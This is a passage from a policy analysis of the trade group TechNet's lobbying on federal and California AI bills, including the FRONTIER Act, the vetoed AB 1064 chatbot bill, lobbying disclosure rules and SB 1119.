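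In July the same legislators introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork. It goes further than SB 53. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following their own frameworks. For the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, an organization licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether their safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of their models to outweigh the catastrophic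 risks.

The bill is meant to address TechNet's two main objections to mandatory audits, the lack of technical standards and the risk to trade secrets. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for the licensed assessments, along with rules for protecting trade secrets and keeping the assessors independent of the AI industry. The department might write bad rules or miss the deadline, but TechNet could no longer object that there was no plan for writing them.

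In her response, Moore called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation", according to TechNet. She didn't mention audits or repeat TechNet's objection to rules based on a developer's size, although the FRONTIER Act relies heavily on such rules.

In 2026, TechNet endorsed nine federal AI bills by name. Among other things, the bills would fund AI education and worker training, speed up permits for energy projects, and modernize the electric grid. Based on TechNet's descriptions, none would impose a safety duty on frontier developers.

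So TechNet has firmly backed preemption but has supported binding federal duties only in general terms. This doesn't prove bad faith. Obernolte and Trahan had invited comments on a draft, and a group that endorses a bill too early loses leverage over the details. TechNet's members may also disagree about audits, and Moore may be unable to promise their support. But TechNet was much firmer and more specific with California, detailing the changes it required before it would drop its opposition. A similar list for the FRONTIER Act, or an endorsement of it with the audits intact, would be good evidence that TechNet wants a national safety law and not just an end to state ones.

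Congress has been slow to act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The leaders of top AI companies instead signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, while the binding rules for frontier developers were still coming from the states.

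### The case against preemption

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". He argued that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would end states' ability to go beyond what Congress requires while the technology was changing quickly. He added that state legislators had protected the public from tech companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

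His group had run advertisements urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". That overstated the draft's effect, because states could keep their laws on how AI is used, and the limits on other state laws would expire after three years. The expiry date also weakens the objection that Congress might preempt the states and then neglect the subject.

Still, critics had reason to fear a wider effect than the text suggested. It isn't always clear whether a law regulates a model's development or its use. Texas's ban on AI systems intended to encourage self-harm could be read either way, since a company might have to retrain a model to comply. Companies would have an incentive to argue in court that any inconvenient state law regulated development.

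Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk and loss of control of AI systems. But he said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more for children and consumers than the draft would. If the draft leaves state laws on how AI is used alone, many of those protections would survive. His test is still a good one, and it is a fair way to judge TechNet's position too. A ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them fails the test. The FRONTIER Act might pass it for catastrophic risk, because it would require more of the largest developers than SB 53 does.

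Carson and Steinhauser were criticizing the draft. Neither mentioned TechNet or Moore in the remarks that Roll Call reported.

### Why a member might leave, or stay

Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, in September 2026 over a disagreement about chip exports. ITI had asked Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defense bill. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* reported that one would give Congress time to review certain chip sales to adversaries, another would make companies track their AI chips to prevent smuggling, and the third would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic supported all three. ITI replied that its opposition reflected a "broad consensus" of its members.

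It's less certain whether Anthropic still belongs to TechNet. Axios reported no break between them, but TechNet's membership announcements wouldn't show one. If Anthropic has stayed, that decision is harder to explain as a formality, because Anthropic was evidently willing to leave ITI when it lobbied against bills Anthropic supported, and TechNet did something similar with SB 53.

ITI wanted the chip bills dropped, while TechNet wanted SB 53 amended, and SB 53 became law anyway. A company might reasonably tolerate TechNet's lobbying but not ITI's. It might also think it can influence an association's position more as a member, although there is no public sign that Anthropic changed TechNet's position on SB 53.

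Anthropic also had a practical reason to value TechNet in 2026, because TechNet supported it in court against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. TechNet joined a brief in the federal court in Northern California in March. It later joined other groups in supporting Anthropic at an appeals court in Washington, where they argued that the government had turned "a contract dispute about commercial contracting terms" into a threat to the whole industry's government business. In June TechNet led another brief in the California case, arguing that the Pentagon had misused its national security powers to punish a company without due process. After the August ruling, TechNet said the court had cited its core arguments.

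Anthropic left ITI within weeks of the ruling, even though ITI had also signed the briefs and a company fighting the federal government might tolerate some unwelcome lobbying to keep such allies.

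## AB 1064 and the charge that trade groups hide who is speaking

Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually stated their own positions on SB 1047 and SB 53, but were much quieter about AB 1064. The Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) lists no chatbot developers among the bill's opponents as of September 8, 2025. The six opponents it lists are all associations: TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association of California and CalBroadband. If companies used their trade groups to hide their own positions on any of these bills, they probably did so on AB 1064.

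### What the bill would have required

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064. Its sponsor was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), besides regulating chatbots, the first version would have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and made developers classify their systems by the harm they might do to children. By September legislators had narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and dropped its whistleblower protections and a restriction on training AI on children's personal information.

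The final bill defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained, humanlike relationship. To qualify, a chatbot had to remember past conversations to personalize later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The bill exempted customer service bots and workplace tools.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating; having sexually explicit conversations; offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision; and prioritizing validation of a child's beliefs over facts or safety. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and families could have sued if a child suffered actual harm.

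Bauer-Kahan said public outcry over reports and lawsuits helped the bill through the legislature. The parents of two teenage boys who died by suicide had sued chatbot companies. One boy had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and the other had used ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, confirms that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots if they simulated a sustained relationship, as ChatGPT allegedly had. The bill passed the Senate 31 to 6, and the Assembly approved the final version 60 to 8.

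### The objection that the bill was too broad

TechNet and four other groups sent two joint letters against the bill. The first, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), went to a Senate committee in August. On September 19, they asked Newsom to veto the bill in a second letter, which CCIA (2025) published under the same title. Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, signed both for TechNet.

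The groups told Newsom that the bill "might, in practice, sweep in effectively all chatbots". This was an exaggeration, since the bill covered only chatbots that had all three features and simulated a relationship. But the bill didn't define an emotion-based question, and the groups pointed out that a chatbot might ask one just by prompting a child to write in a journal about their feelings. Some of their other examples were out of date. They thanked legislators for exempting customer service bots, then a page later warned that the bill might cover a tech support bot, an example carried over from the August letter.

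Their concern about general-purpose chatbots was more serious. In another letter, quoted in the legislature's analysis, a CCIA-led coalition asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. A kind answer might put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts. A developer can also make harmful answers rare but can't easily show that a language model is incapable of giving them. The word "foreseeably" would have helped companies in court, but a cautious company might still have blocked minors altogether.

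The groups' estimate of the cost to California was much weaker. They warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. They based these numbers on forecasts of AI's whole contribution to economic growth and assumed that California would miss out on most of it. A law on minors' use of companion chatbots seems very unlikely to have that effect.

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13. He called the behavior it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The coalition's letter had argued that the bill effectively banned minors from using general-purpose AI. Lima-Strong (2025), a journalist, noted the resemblance in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

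Newsom could have reached the same conclusion by reading the bill, so this resemblance doesn't show that the letters persuaded him. He also had a milder alternative in SB 243, a bill by State Senator Steve Padilla that he signed on the day of the veto. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to remind minors to take breaks. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on SB 243's final amendments.

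TechNet thanked Newsom for the veto and wrote that it "shares the goal of AB 1064". In TechNet's statement, Boykin said the bill threatened students' access to learning tools and to "potentially life-saving medical treatments", but he didn't explain how. The bill would have allowed a chatbot to offer therapy if a licensed professional supervised it.

### Who did what in the campaign

The four main groups that fought AB 1064 had different backers and did not all want the same thing. The American Innovators Network was a new coalition of startups and entrepreneurs led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives the best account of what each group did, based on state lobbying filings and Meta's library of political ads.

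| Group | State lobbying on all bills, January–June 2025 | Known actions against AB 1064 | View of SB 243 by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Joint letters; about $10,000 on more than a dozen ads | Still opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | Op-ed by its chief executive | Preferred it to AB 1064 |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Led the joint letters | Preferred it to AB 1064 |
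| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | More than two dozen ads; its own veto request | Asked for a veto |

The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads in three months, but most of them were about other bills or AI regulation in general. Its ads against AB 1064 warned that the bill would "hurt classrooms". TechNet's ads told Californians that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress wrote in the *Times of San Diego* that it would be hard to find an AI tool that didn't fit the bill's definition. The op-ed circulated in the legislature before the final votes.

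TechNet's ad budget was small for a statewide campaign. It spent much more on lobbying, $200,000, but that money also paid for work on many other bills.

### Who the critics blamed

Bauer-Kahan mainly blamed the companies. She told Lima-Strong that no opponent had ever before brought in extra lobbyists to fight her so late, and after the veto she said that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech". In February 2026 she said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) could not verify that figure but found some support for her point. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Meta spent nearly $5 million. Both spent much more in the second half of the year than in the first, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they had lobbied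 on.

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said Newsom had been under "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby". Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Steyer said it was sad that "the big tech companies" had fought the bill, but he didn't name TechNet.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large tech companies, made the charge of concealment most directly. Its *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* described lobbyists, ads and new super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections) as "all designed to muddy who's speaking for whom". It named TechNet for its ads and lobbying, and the American Innovators Network for spreading "false concerns". After the veto, the group's director, Sacha Haworth,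 said in its *CA* that AB 1064 was the industry's "top-priority bill to kill" that year.

None of the three named Linda Moore in these remarks. Boykin spoke for TechNet throughout.

The group's California branch also produced the most widely quoted figure for the campaign. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) reported the branch's estimate that tech companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying "against the measures", apparently meaning AB 1064 and SB 243. But Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, gave the same figure for tech companies' lobbying in Sacramento generally. Wu's description is more plausible, because lobbying filings list the bills an organization worked on but not how much it spent on each.

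The estimate pools money from companies and associations. The four groups in the table together spent about $500,000 in those six months, or a fifth of the total if the estimate includes them. TechNet's share would be at most 8 percent, even if it had worked on nothing else. However, the estimate covers only the first half of 2025, so it misses the weeks before the final votes, when lobbying was probably most intense. The industry plausibly spent millions of dollars on lobbying that year, but nobody has shown how much of it went toward defeating AB 1064.

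### Lobbyists in the rotunda

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, looked at AB 1018, a different bill from the same session. The bill, called the Automated Decisions Safety Act, would have required companies to test AI systems used in areas such as hiring and housing for discrimination. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a California nonprofit, said in SOMO's *The United States* that about a hundred people were lobbying in the Capitol rotunda in the last days of the session. By her count, half were there just to kill AB 1018. The bill's author postponed the vote until 2026.

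SOMO wrote that trade associations such as TechNet "augmented" the lobbyists who worked directly for the big companies. The count comes from one person, Gordon, who was on the other side of the fight. Some of the lobbyists may also have represented insurers, advertisers or banks, which use automated decision systems. The California Chamber of Commerce had helped organize those businesses against the bill.

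Still, the account is useful because it suggests a problem other than concealment. A company that openly sends its own lobbyists to the rotunda may also belong to several associations that send theirs, so a legislator may hear the same company's view four or five times and mistake it for a broad consensus. The opponents of AB 1064 overlapped in this way, so six names on a list of opponents don't represent six independent judgments of the bill. Google and Amazon, for example, belonged to TechNet and CCIA and also funded Chamber of Progress.

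TechNet was also open about its part in the fight over AB 1018 and announced its own advertisements in *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California's Economy*.

### What the public record shows

TechNet opposed AB 1064 openly. It signed public letters, announced its ad campaign and publishes its member list. It is harder to find out which members wanted the bill defeated and who paid for the effort.

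California's disclosure rules don't require associations or their members to answer that. Under *Lobbyist Employer* (1986), a rule from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), an association that hires a lobbyist must report as the employer, but its members don't become employers just by belonging. Members of a "lobbying coalition", a group of ten or more that forms mainly to lobby and shares the cost, must report how much they pay it if they file lobbying reports themselves. But the FPPC's *Reports by Lobbying Coalitions Which Are Lobbyist Employers* (2020) exempts genuine trade associations that are permanent and do more for their members than lobby. TechNet probably qualifies, and if so, no filing has to show a member's ordinary dues as money spent against a bill.

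Filings can sometimes show who paid for a trade group's campaign. In the summer of 2024 Google reported paying $7 million to CCIA, according to LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million*. CCIA ran television and social media ads against two bills that would have made tech companies help fund journalism. The public could see Google's role because it made a large payment for a particular campaign and disclosed it. No comparable payment to TechNet over AB 1064 has come to light.

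There is also good evidence that a company has used other groups to avoid taking a public position. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google didn't share its position on the California privacy bill AB 566 while paying groups including the California Chamber of Commerce to influence such legislation. The Chamber also signed the letters against AB 1064. This makes Tech Oversight's suspicion reasonable, but it isn't evidence about TechNet.

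The most suggestive evidence on AB 1064 is that Google and Meta reported lobbying on the bill while only associations appeared on the official list of opponents. Legislators presumably knew what the companies' lobbyists were telling them, but the public didn't, and lobbying filings don't show which side a company took. The campaign therefore left it unclear to the public who was speaking for whom. Tech Oversight's stronger claim, that this was the purpose, would need evidence such as a request from a member or a record of how TechNet's members voted.

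### The 2026 chatbot bill

Newsom had promised to work on another bill in 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been on opposite sides of the chatbot safety debate, first proposed a ballot measure together. They dropped it after child safety advocates and others objected that the legislature should write the rules.

After the veto, TechNet said it looked forward to "a more balanced approach". In January, though, it led a letter against a bill that would have expanded SB 243, which it had opposed only a few months earlier. In the letter, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the groups asked legislators to let SB 243 take effect first.

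The main bill was SB 1119, which Padilla carried with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It set out how companies should make chatbots safer for minors, instead of barring minors from chatbots that might harm them. The June version required risk assessments, parental controls, a crisis protocol and annual independent audits. It also set default limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Steyer's group supported the bill.

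TechNet's position was "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). It did not sign the coalition's April letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), and wrote to the committee separately. TechNet complained that companies would have to follow two sets of rules on reminders and suicide prevention, one from each law. A company could often satisfy both by following the stricter set, but the committee agreed that Padilla might want to align them. TechNet also had a fair point about time limits, which might make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for schoolwork.

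TechNet's other main objection was to the audits. It reminded the committee that legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 "following industry engagement". That is unusually direct evidence of the industry's influence. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because it had been weakened.

OpenAI, one of TechNet's best-known members, disagreed with it about SB 1119. On August 28, OpenAI told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists independent audits among the provisions the company backed. TechNet had opposed mandatory audits, though its last recorded position dates from July 1 and may have softened after later amendments. Because OpenAI had publicly endorsed the audits, it could hardly have been using TechNet to conceal its position by then, but its letter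 doesn't show what it had asked for in private earlier in the year.

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The audits stayed in the law, as Lau and colleagues noted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Newsom simply did what the tech lobby wanted on children's chatbots. He had said that he rejected AB 1064 because it might keep minors from using chatbots, and a year later he signed a demanding law that allows them to.
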